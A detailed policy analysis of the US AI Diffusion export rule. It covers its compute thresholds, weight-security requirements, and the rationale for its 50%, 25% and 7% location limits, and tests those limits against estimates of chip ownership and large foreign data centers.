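Read literally, the exception would have given developers less freedom to fine-tune models just below the threshold than models above it. Suppose a developer trains a model in Virginia with 9 × 10^25 operations and wants to fine-tune it in Brazil with another 2 × 10^25. The additional training is less than 25% of the original, but it brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the finished model a covered one. The exception applies to "fine-tuning an AI model specified in ECCN 4E091", and this model would not be in that category when fine-tuning began. BIS might well have interpreted the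 exception more generously.

Another problem is that BIS did not mention reinforcement learning in the definition of ECCN 4E091. In this kind of training, which usually follows pre-training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The operations that adjust the weights clearly count, because BIS included all training after pre-training. It is less clear whether the operations that produce the attempts also count, and they can make up most of the total.

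BIS's provision on data from other models is the closest guide. BIS treated different versions of a model as a single source of data, so it seems to cover a model that learns from its own attempts. On that reading, the operations that produce the attempts count only if training on them makes up more than 10% of the training operations. This creates a sharp jump:

| Operations (× 10^25) | Developer A | Developer B |
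|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 | 8 |
| Adjusting the weights in reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 1 |
| Share of training that uses the attempts | 9% | 11% |
| Producing the attempts | 3, not counted | 3, counted |
| Total for the threshold | 8.8 | 12 |

Developer A's model stays below the threshold and Developer B's exceeds it, although the two runs are almost the same size. But BIS also wrote that developers should count the operations for "all steps" of pre-training and later training. If producing the attempts counts as such a step, both models exceed the threshold.

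The same uncertainty affects where companies could have done the work. The chips that produce attempts can be in a different building from the chips that adjust the weights, so a company could have produced attempts in Brazil and sent them to Virginia for training. It might have called the Brazilian work inference, the ordinary running of a model, but the attempts serve only to train the model, so BIS could have called it training "in part". The company might then have relied on the 25% allowance, if reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning and the model was already above the threshold. A developer that put as many operations into reinforcement learning as into pre-training could not have done all of the reinforcement learning in Brazil under the allowance.

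### Where companies could store the weights

Running a model in a data center requires a copy of its weights there. Paragraph 8 allowed a validated company to store the weights of covered models in any country on the allied list. It could also store them in other countries, except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if a company headquartered in an allied-list country owned or operated the facility and the facility met BIS's security requirements by January 15, 2026. An American company could have kept the weights in a Brazilian-owned data center that it operated itself, but not in one that a Brazilian company both owned and operated.

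Besides setting general standards for buildings and computer systems, BIS required companies to keep model weights on devices that held no other organization's data and to limit the rate at which information could leave through every connection to the weights. If someone could copy out the whole model within six months at the permitted rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for running or fine-tuning the model. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. Most busy services would therefore have needed the narrow interface. BIS also told companies not to give unescorted access to the data center to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

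Companies without validated status needed a license or a license exception to send covered weights to any country. The exception covered recipients headquartered in countries on the allied list, in any location except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, if they met the same security requirements. BIS would presume denial of license applications for recipients headquartered elsewhere. A Brazilian bank, for example, could use a covered model through an interface but could expect BIS to refuse it a copy. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country, so BIS waived the license requirement for regular employees of companies headquartered in countries on the allied list.

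BIS claimed authority over covered weights produced in foreign data centers that used advanced chips under American export control, so developers could not avoid the control by training abroad. For example, a model that a French company trained in France on Nvidia chips would be subject to the American rules, and would remain so after fine-tuning on other hardware.

Companies could avoid these limits by publishing a model's weights, since BIS did not control published weights and nothing in Supplement No. 10 prevented publication. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this gave countries outside the allied list an incentive to favor open models. Publishing would have helped validated companies less, because a model's weights are still unpublished during training. A validated company that planned to publish a covered model would probably have needed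 BIS's permission to train it in Brazil.

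## The reasons for keeping frontier training at home, and the replies

When BIS released the diffusion rule, Jake Sullivan said it would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States "and closely allied countries". The White House fact sheet warned against offshoring AI and promised to let companies expand abroad "while keeping frontier training at home". These aims differ, since a training cluster in Norway would satisfy only the first. BIS pursued the first aim by banning training in countries outside the allied list, and the second through the 50% share.

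In its press release, BIS warned that more capable models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order that President Biden signed the next day, added that the United States might come to rely on other countries' infrastructure to develop and run powerful AI if companies did not build enough at home.

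### Theft of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without paying for it. The argument for caring where a data center is rests on the fact that a company can defend it against burglars and hackers much better than against the government that controls the police, the power supply and the visas of the company's staff.

The obvious reply is that Washington can demand good security at any site. BIS largely accepted this, since it let American companies store the most advanced weights in secure data centers they ran in countries such as Brazil. If a finished model was safe enough there, the risk of theft alone does not explain why a company needed permission to train it there.

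One possible explanation, which neither the press release nor the fact sheet offers, is that security rules designed for running a model are harder to apply to training. A company can put a finished model behind a narrow interface and limit how fast data leaves the building. During training, engineers need much wider access and save many intermediate copies of the weights. But Biden's order also required security standards at data centers on American federal land, so officials did not think that being in the United States was protection enough.

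Barath Harithas of CSIS describes a different risk, that a foreign subsidiary might train a model above the threshold and then send the weights to China. Guards and rate limits would not help much, because the customer would be entitled to the weights. The remedy is to check who is training the model, and a cloud company has to do that whether the data center is in Virginia or Malaysia.

Much AI know-how can also spread without any theft of model weights. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, released a little more than four months earlier. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's outputs or through informal conversations in Silicon Valley.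 Limits on where data centers are located would not have blocked either route.

### Pressure from host governments, and attacks

A host government can gain influence over a data center without seizing it. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), points out that a state can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital in its territory. It can tax the site, require local partners or insist that data stay in the country. The study compares large hosts to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. It argues that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power would probably let a host do real damage if it could credibly take that share offline.

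On this reasoning, the 7% limit would have reduced a host country's leverage without removing it. A company that lost its whole site in the United Arab Emirates would have kept at least 93% of its computing power, though its customers in the region might have lost service.

The host also depends on the company. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a host does not automatically control the models trained on its territory, that the chips come from abroad, and that a model falls behind unless its developer keeps updating it. A government that seized a data center would get chips that owners normally replace within three to six years. This dependence gives a host good reason not to pressure a company over taxes, but it would matter less to a government that wanted to copy one model once.

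Iran's attacks on data centers in neighboring countries are the clearest evidence so far that location matters. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Iranian military also publicly threatened Stargate UAE, a data center planned for OpenAI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Security measures like those in BIS's standards, such as windowless server areas and guard patrols, offer little protection against drones.

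Country-by-country limits would also have been a crude defense against this danger. A company could have placed 7% of its computing power in each of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, leaving 21% within range of the same attacks. Because BIS set no limit for any single ally, an American company could have put half of its computing power in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory.

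### Diversion of chips to China

Every data center abroad is another place from which chips could reach China. Harithas reads the rule as an admission that BIS could not police them all, so it tried to reduce the number of surplus chips in the world. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) notes that officials also still worried about Chinese institutions that rented chips abroad or hid behind shell companies there. Malaysia was the leading example. CSIS cites projections that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, would lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity there by 2027.

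These are good reasons to limit sales to unvetted buyers, but weaker reasons to limit a vetted American company. BIS required universal validated end users to guard their sites, account for their chips twice a year and watch their customers. Officials also wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers, according to the Carnegie Endowment commentary. A chip in such a company's own data center in Brazil is less likely to end up in China than one sold by a local distributor.

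The location limits could even have worked against the gatekeeping. Harithas expected owners of new data centers outside the allied list to lease them to American cloud companies, because those companies could install chips at once while local firms waited for approval. But each American company could place only 7% of its AI computing power in any one of those countries, which limited how much data center space it could use there.

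A Chinese company can use a rented chip in Virginia over the internet as easily as one in Malaysia. Limiting where chips are located does not prevent this unless the government also restricts who may rent them.

Egan reports that smugglers have supplied China with advanced chips despite the controls, and she recommends stronger enforcement and technical protections for the chips. In April 2025, her think tank, CNAS (2025), endorsed the diffusion rule's main security aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling. It also urged officials to write only rules they could enforce. Smuggling is evidence that the danger was real, but it does not show that setting a share for each company would have stopped it.

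### Bargaining power and Chinese suppliers

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation describes the rule as the government's attempt to shape how AI spread around the world by using access to chips as leverage.

Officials' model for trading chip access for concessions was their dealings with G42, an Emirati technology company. Under the 2023 controls, G42 needed American licenses for Nvidia chips. After months of negotiation, it sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and became a partner of Microsoft, and Washington granted some of the licenses. According to the Carnegie Endowment commentary, the Biden administration considered this a success but found the process too slow to repeat country by country. The diffusion rule offered standard terms instead. In return for a doubled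 quota, the White House wanted arrangements on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

Such leverage lasts only while buyers have no other good supplier. In the Rhodium Group study *Silent Saboteurs*, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) infer that one purpose of the rule was to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to compete. Opponents, including Nvidia and Oracle, which lobbied against the rule, thought it would instead send those countries to China. The Middle East Institute later made the same argument about the Gulf, warning that turning away Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would leave a gap for China to fill. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also argued that withholding chips would drive the Gulf states away, according to Fast Company (2025).

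The evidence since then favors the officials on hardware. A country that rejected American terms could not simply have bought the equivalent from China. In January 2025 the officials said China needed all the advanced chips it could make or buy, and that they saw no sign it could export many. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced AI chips. CSIS cited a forecast that China would have made 1.8 million of Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies installed 14.3 million chips in the United States, which were also more powerful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's output equaled only 1 to 4% of American AI chip production in 2025 and would equal 1 to 2% in 2026.

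Harithas thought it more likely that countries outside the allied list would comply for now while investing in modest chips of their own for particular industrial tasks, pooling their computing power and building on free models. They would aim to depend less on Washington, without matching Nvidia or joining China. There are signs of this desire for independence even among allies. Egan found close American partners calling for computing power that the United States does not control, and by 2026 France and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing a joint data center venture worth more than $30 billion. Tariffs and other disputes with Washington also encouraged such efforts, so these signs do not prove that the diffusion rule was the cause.

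Controlling chips also gives little control over which models run on them. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and cloud companies outside China soon offered the model on their own machines. A country can therefore run Chinese AI on American chips. Goujon and colleagues thought the rapid adoption of DeepSeek's model had already weakened the assumption that American models would be the world's default.

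A fixed share is poorly suited to bargaining, because a negotiator wants to be able to offer more in return for more. BIS could do that with the country quotas, but the 7% limit was the same for Poland as for Saudi Arabia. Goujon and colleagues also found no way in the rule for a country to earn a place on the allied list. Harithas proposed an intermediate group for countries that tightened their own controls. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that making a separate deal with each country would mean dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the government had the staff to handle.

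### Foreign power and capital

In December 2024, Winter-Levy wrote in *The AI Export Dilemma* that policymakers would have to reconcile national security with economic constraints. The two can conflict when companies choose where to build. Harithas writes that cloud companies go where power is cheap, obstacles are few and governments offer money, and that those places may not share American priorities.

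LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* argues that if one developer gets cheap energy and capital in the Gulf, its competitors feel pressure to follow, even if they would all rather stay in the United States. No single company can stop this by holding back, but a limit on every company can, because none of them would then lose ground to a rival by building at home. This is the best economic case for a rule like the 50% share.

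The appeal of building abroad depends on how much cheap power is worth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. They estimate that an American one is worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million, and opening a year late about $550 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the expense, and their prices are similar everywhere. So a country attracts data centers mainly by getting them running early.

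By that measure the Gulf had only a small advantage. Before any delay from the war with Iran, the model's estimated time from project approval to running chips was 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In one scenario, where the war delays Emirati projects by six months and raises construction and insurance costs, the Emirates fall slightly behind the United States. The paper describes its conclusions as tentative, and a 100-megawatt site is smaller than those that now train frontier models.

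The Gulf countries could not have powered the whole AI industry. They generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, and AI data centers may use hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030.

The serious objection to a domestic share is that America may not have enough electricity. In the same model, a one-year delay moves the United States from second place to fifth. Such delays are plausible. New power sources that joined the American grid in 2023 had taken an average of five years to connect, compared with less than two years for those that joined between 2000 and 2007. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, has sold its output through 2028. Legislators in several states have proposed blocking new data centers.

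The research firm Epoch AI expects AI data centers to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Half of that is 50 gigawatts, and by one estimate the American grid gained about that much baseload-equivalent capacity between 2000 and 2023. The comparison is rough and does not forecast what the rule would have required, because the 50% limit applied to each company.

Allied countries could have supplied some of the power. Goujon and colleagues looked for countries that had recently built more generating capacity than they needed to meet growing demand. The United States had an average surplus of 90 terawatt-hours a year, enough to run about 10 gigawatts of data centers constantly. China's surplus was more than 400 terawatt-hours. Of the ten countries with the largest surpluses, six were either the United States or on the allied list. Egan recommends working with Australia and the United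 Kingdom to get around American bottlenecks, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a wider coalition of democracies that also includes India. Scarce American power is therefore a strong objection to keeping 50% in the United States, but a weaker one to keeping 75% in allied countries as a group.

### The order to build on federal land

The Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that the diffusion rule made sense only alongside permitting and energy reforms that would let companies build at home. The Biden administration took a first step on January 14, 2025, when it tried to supply some of the missing power through an order offering federal land for "frontier AI data centers". The order defined these as sites capable of developing a model that roughly matched the state of the art. That definition would have moved with the best models, published or not, whereas the export rule's 10^26 threshold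 could rise only as published models advanced.

The White House set a tight schedule:

- By February 28, 2025, the Defense and Energy departments were each to find at least three suitable sites, if possible.
- By March 31, they were to invite bids from companies.
- By June 30, they were to announce the winners.
- The winners were to aim to start construction by January 1, 2026 and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

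The Interior Department was to look for nearby land for clean power plants, and to designate at least five zones for geothermal energy.

The government offered land and faster permits but no money. Companies would pay fair market rent and the cost of environmental reviews and any transmission lines they needed. They would also have to secure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. The lease terms would have required them to let the government's AI Safety Institute help evaluate their models for national security risks, and to plan to offer spare computing power to startups.

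A company with a 1-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates would have needed about 7.1 gigawatts of similar chips in the United States. If each of the six federal sites had supplied one gigawatt, together they would still have fallen short of that amount, though the company could also have counted the data centers it already had.

The Trump administration at first kept the project going. On April 7, 2025, the Energy Department asked companies, utilities and communities for ideas about building AI data centers on its land (PolicyRisk, *DOE Eyes Federal Deserts for Massive AI Data Center Boom*, 2025). It still hoped to start construction by the end of 2025 and finish by the end of 2027. But it accepted replies until May 7, so it was still collecting ideas after the date Biden's order set for inviting bids. President Trump revoked that order in July 2025, as part of his own order on faster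 permits for data centers.

Meanwhile, companies found power on private land, often in ways that Biden's order would not have allowed. Many installed gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for the grid. OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, got its first turbine permit within two weeks of applying, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In Indiana, Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. On-site gas costs more than grid power and is poorly suited to the very largest sites, so most operators regard it as temporary. Still, these projects suggest that a domestic share was less impractical than the grid figures alone imply, at least in states that welcomed data centers.

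### Cheaper training

All of the limits counted chips or operations, and developers keep finding ways to do more with both. Egan cites research that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Over two years that is three halvings, so the requirement falls to an eighth:

10^26 operations ÷ 2^(24 ÷ 8) = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

If the trend held, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 operations in January 2027. A buyer with 1,700 H100s, the yearly allowance for small orders, could then do the training in about seven months instead of 4.7 years.

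DeepSeek's R1, which came out a week after BIS released the rule, made this argument famous. But Goujon and colleagues concluded that R1 did not remove the need for very large clusters, because leading developers use efficiency gains to build more powerful models instead of cheaper ones. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the ban on advanced chips is a bigger problem for his company than a lack of money.

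Whether more efficient training defeats the limits depends on their purpose. If the purpose is to stay ahead, a new method that makes every chip twice as useful improves a company's chips in Virginia as much as those in Brazil, and Brazil still has 7% of the total. A percentage limit therefore keeps its effect, unlike a limit on the number of chips. If the purpose is to keep a particular dangerous ability, such as help with biological weapons, out of certain hands, only the absolute amount of computing power matters, and any limit on chips weakens each year. A RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), similarly concludes that controls on dangerous AI in general can weaken even when the policy stays the same, and that they may delay the danger without containing it permanently.

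CSIS calculated that the fixed country quota of 50,000 H100s equals only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, so the quota would have shrunk relative to the latest clusters. It would also have let a country train models that were out of its reach when BIS set the number.

### The choice of 50, 25 and 7

None of these arguments leads to a particular percentage, and officials did not publicize a calculation that did. BIS stated the shares in its press release without explaining them. The White House said only that 7% would probably be "hundreds of thousands of chips" in a country. For 7% to equal even 200,000 H100s, a company would need a fleet of about 2.9 million. BIS explained more about the quotas for national validated end users, which it tied to the size of training clusters a generation earlier.

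Supporters of the rule said the 50% and 25% shares would have little immediate effect because they matched the existing pattern, with more than half of the world's AI computing power already in the United States. Harithas noted that more than three-quarters was in the United States and the allied countries combined. Goujon and colleagues concluded that the Biden administration wanted to guide future growth, not move what companies had already built. The existing distribution helps explain the choice of 50% and 25%, but it is not evidence that keeping 40% at home would have been dangerous or that 60% would have been safer.

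The 7% figure is harder to explain. It may have been meant to spread the risk, since a company needed at least four countries to use its whole 25%. It would also have kept any one site well below the size of a company's main training cluster. If a developer used 30% of its computing power for its largest run, 7% would be less than a quarter of what the run needed. But 6% or 8% would have served both purposes about as well, and paragraph 7 of the rule already prohibited the most advanced closed training in those countries without permission.

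The security arguments are weakest for the 50% share. BIS had put Norway and Japan on the allied list because it trusted their controls, so the risk of theft or diversion gives little reason to prefer Virginia to either country. That leaves the fear of depending on any foreign country, even a friendly one, and the wish to keep the industry at home. A government may reasonably act on both, but a shortage of American electricity counts more against these reasons than against the security arguments.

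## Whether the limits would have changed where companies build

The largest American cloud companies could probably have met the 50% and 25% limits without moving any chips. The 7% limit was more likely to change plans, mostly for companies with fewer chips and for very large campuses in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. There appears to be no public breakdown of any of these companies' AI chips by country. Checking whether they would have met the limits therefore means combining world totals, estimates of who owns the chips, and data on individual sites.

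### AI computing power by country

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI or people using its data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of publicly reported clusters and covered an estimated 10–20% of the world total as of March 2025. Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the clusters' performance in the United States in May 2025 and 15% in China, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. Chinese owners disclose little, so a Federal Reserve note (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. If that is correct, the American share was somewhat below three-quarters.

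In October 2026 Epoch AI published a count of AI computing power by country, based on customs records and Chinese chip production. This method can cover far more of the total because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China and about 18% in other countries. China's share was higher by number of chips, at 18%, because its chips are weaker on average.

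Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this discrepancy consistent with large-scale smuggling, so some of the chips that seem to be in Malaysia may be in China. Still, two quite different methods put the American share between 70% and 75%, which makes a large error less likely.

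*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at only 5%. Most of that is presumably in countries on the allied list. Subtracting it from the 18% leaves about 13% for Japan, Canada, Australia and the other non-European allies, plus all the countries where the 7% limit would have applied. The figures have different dates and methods, so the 13% is a rough ceiling.

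The American share has also been rising. It was 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to 何. BIS had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule a year earlier, so companies were putting most of their new chips in the United States though no rule required it. This is good evidence that the 50% limit matched what the industry wanted to do anyway. It is weaker evidence about the 7% limit, because the largest Gulf projects were not yet running and many host countries still needed American licenses.

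### Who owns the chips

The limits applied to companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses chipmakers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' reports to estimate how much AI computing power each company owns. Google owns the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned an estimated 71% of the total at the end of 2025.

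The table shows what 7% of each fleet would have been. The projections assume that each company keeps its share of the world total and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year. Josh You found that rate for the period since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The world's stock would then grow from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 53 million a year later and 137 million at the end of 2027.

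| Company | Chips owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 7% of fleet, end of 2025 | 7% of fleet, end of 2026 (projected) | 7% of fleet, end of 2027 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 350,000 | 930,000 | 2.4 million |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 245,000 | 650,000 | 1.7 million |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 175,000 | 470,000 | 1.2 million |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 160,000 | 430,000 | 1.1 million |
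| Oracle | 1 million | 70,000 | 190,000 | 480,000 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 39,000 | 100,000 | 260,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents (range 1.3 to 2.2 million) and Anthropic 1.2 million (range 0.8 to 1.7 million). Nearly all of these chips belonged to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, and would have counted toward those companies' shares.

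These estimates are of the chips each company controls, whereas BIS's test was ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies "without strict legal/financial criteria", and notes that outside investors jointly own some of the computing power it credits to technology companies, including at some of xAI's data centers. Some fleets might therefore have been smaller under BIS's test than in the table, which would have made those companies' allowances smaller too.

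### Which limit would have bound first

The five largest owners as a group were well below the 50% limit. They owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, and only about 18% of the world's total was outside the United States and China. Even if they had owned all of that 18%, it would have made up about 25% of their combined computing power (18 ÷ 71). Subtracting Europe leaves 13% of the world's total, so by the same calculation at most about 18% of their computing power was outside the allied list, below the limit of 25%. The true shares must be lower, because other companies also own chips abroad and part of the 13% is in allied countries.

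A single company could have exceeded the 50% limit. To do so, Google would have needed to own about 69% of AI computing power outside the United States and China, which is not believable. Microsoft would have needed about 49% and Amazon 35%. Oracle would have needed only 14%, so world totals cannot rule out that it would have exceeded the limit.

The data on individual companies are thinner:

- **xAI** is the clearest case. It mostly uses its two Colossus sites in Memphis, and its smaller known sites are in Portland and Georgia, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its share abroad was probably close to zero.
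- **Anthropic** had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. That is roughly 40% of what it used, at one American site.
- **OpenAI** may use a CoreWeave data center in Norway with about 51,000 H100-equivalents, in the data on Globaia, a website that copied Epoch AI's site list in September 2026. Epoch AI labels that link speculative. If it is correct, the site held about 3% of OpenAI's computing power.
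- **Meta** has no cloud business, so it has less reason than the others to put chips near foreign customers.
- **Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle** rent computing power to customers around the world, and the public data do not allow a useful split between allied and other countries.

Nearly all the companies would have reached the 7% limit first, because one campus is enough to reach it. Globaia's copy shows a data center in Georgia that runs Nvidia B300 chips equivalent to about 32,000 H100s on 28 megawatts. At that ratio, the limit would have allowed Oracle only about 61 megawatts in the United Arab Emirates at the end of 2025, and Google about 300.

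### The largest sites abroad

Epoch AI also tracks individual large data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is power for the servers, excluding cooling. The five largest were all in the United States. In the September copy of the data, the tracked sites held about 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, or 35–43% of the world total, depending on how many of the chips already sold were running. The project began with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and may still cover foreign sites less well.

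These are the largest foreign projects for which the site data or announcements give power, with two smaller ones in allied countries for comparison:

| Site | Host | Power | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW planned | G42 and American companies | Various |
| Stargate UAE (part of the campus) | Abu Dhabi | 1,000 MW by early 2028 | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
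| DayOne Nusajaya | Johor, Malaysia | 473 MW | Not known | Not known |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Hebei, China | 169 MW | Alibaba | Probably Alibaba |
| CoreWeave Norway | Øvrebø, Norway | 42 MW | CoreWeave | Possibly OpenAI |
| Southgate Melbourne | Melbourne, Australia | 41 MW | Firmus | Not known |

The Abu Dhabi projects are large even by American standards, though OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, should reach 2 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The Abu Dhabi projects are also mostly unbuilt. In satellite images that Epoch AI had posted by August 2026, two Stargate UAE buildings were partly complete and no chips were running.

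### Testing Stargate UAE

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the site will hold about 2.02 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2028. Suppose that one American company with universal status owned all of them and had no other chips in the country. Its fleet would have to be at least

2.02 million ÷ 0.07 = 28.9 million H100-equivalents.

On the projection above, Oracle, the American cloud company most closely involved, would have about 6.8 million at the end of 2027, and Microsoft would have 24 million. Only Google, with 34 million, would be large enough for the project to fit within the 7% limit. The limit would therefore have blocked the project as planned if Oracle had owned the chips.

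Epoch AI thinks G42, the Emirati technology company, probably owns them. As a company from outside the allied list, G42 could have applied only for national status. The last quota BIS set, for 2027, was about 320,000 H100s. The finished site would have more than six times that computing power, so it would have needed a much higher quota or several owners. OpenAI and Oracle, which were to operate the site jointly according to Converge Digest, would also have needed validated status.

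Whether the first phase alone would have exceeded G42's quota depends on how chips are counted. The phase was to have 200 megawatts, enough for about 91,000 B300-type chips if all of that is IT power. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which makes these worth about 230,000 H100s, below the quota of 270,000 for the last quarter of 2026. Under TPP, the measure BIS uses, each chip counts as about 3.8 H100s rather than 2.5, as implied by CSIS's conversion of 50,000 H100s into 13,000 GB300s. The first phase would then be worth about 350,000 H100s, and G42 would have exceeded its quota before finishing this first fifth of the site.

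This difference affects every test here that uses Epoch AI's figures. A company that put its newest chips in the Gulf would have reached the 7% limit sooner than estimated.

### The rest of the Gulf

The American part of the Emirati plans fits the limits surprisingly well. The deal announced in May 2025 would let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, Egan reports. G42 was to get roughly 20% of them, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted on IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). If American companies owned the other 400,000 and all were GB300s, one year's share would equal about 1 million H100s by Epoch AI's measure. Seven percent of the five largest fleets was also about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, and would have been about 2.7 million by the end of 2026.

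In theory, the whole campus could also have fitted within the 7% limit. American companies would own four of its five gigawatts if ownership of the data centers followed the same 80:20 split. Epoch AI expects 100 gigawatts or more worldwide in 2030. If the five companies still owned 71% of that, 7% of their fleets would be about 5 gigawatts.

But the five companies would have had to divide the campus roughly in proportion to their fleets, which is not how companies choose sites. Google would have taken the largest part, and Meta, which has no cloud customers to serve there, would have taken more than Oracle. The limit would have favored the biggest owners, and smaller ones would have had to rent from them, choose national status instead or give up part of their plans.

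Some other projects were announced with a price but no figure in megawatts. Envisioning's *Hyperscale AI Data Center Build-out* lists a $10 billion AI hub that Google Cloud plans with the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and more than $15 billion that Microsoft has committed to the Emirates through 2029. A B300 data center costs about $33,000 per H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's site data. If all the money went into such data centers, Google would get about 300,000 H100-equivalents, within its 7% limit at the end of 2025. Microsoft would get about 455,000, which is over its limit at that date but well within its projected limit a year later. Newer chips would buy more computing power per dollar, and spending on anything else would buy less, so these figures show only that neither project was plainly impossible under the limits.

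If a joint venture between the Saudi companies Humain and STC owned the chips, it would have needed national status and a government-to-government arrangement, whatever the size of its partners' fleets.

### A test case in Malaysia

DayOne Nusajaya in Johor was the fifth-largest AI data center in the world by electrical power in an autumn 2026 version of Epoch AI's list, but it was not among the top five by computing power, which suggests less efficient chips. 473 megawatts would hold about 313,000 H100-equivalents at the density of an older H100 site and about 545,000 at the density of a B300 site.

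If one American company owned all the chips and had no others in Malaysia, it would need a fleet of 4.5 million in the first case and 7.8 million in the second. Google and Microsoft are projected to have large enough fleets for both cases by the end of 2026. Amazon's and Meta's projected fleets would be large enough only with the older chips, and Oracle's would be too small in both cases. A Malaysian or Singaporean owner would have exceeded the national quota of 270,000 in either case. A Chinese owner could not have received either kind of approval.

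Who owns the chips therefore matters more than the size of the building, but the public data do not show who owns them at this site. Epoch AI lists the site under DayOne, which operates data centers, and the chips may belong to DayOne's tenants.

In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the rule to disrupt the plans of data center operators in Johor, India, Brazil and the Middle East. It thought total chip shipments might hardly change, because companies would build more in allied countries or American cloud companies would take over the foreign sites. The shortage of chips since then supports that view. CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the construction of AI data centers, so buyers elsewhere would quickly have taken any chips that could not go to Johor.

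CSIS objected that world totals hide the harm to countries that had built their AI plans on growing access to chips. It noted that Malaysia had been on track to become the third-largest data center country by 2026. A site with 2% of the world's computing power can hold most of Malaysia's capacity even though it barely affects the American share.

### Where companies train frontier models

Developers seldom reveal where they train a model. Microsoft has said that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa. xAI has most of its computing power in Memphis and almost certainly trains there. The largest known sites that Anthropic and OpenAI use are in Indiana and Texas. All five of the world's largest sites by computing power are also American, so most recent frontier training runs probably took place in the United States.

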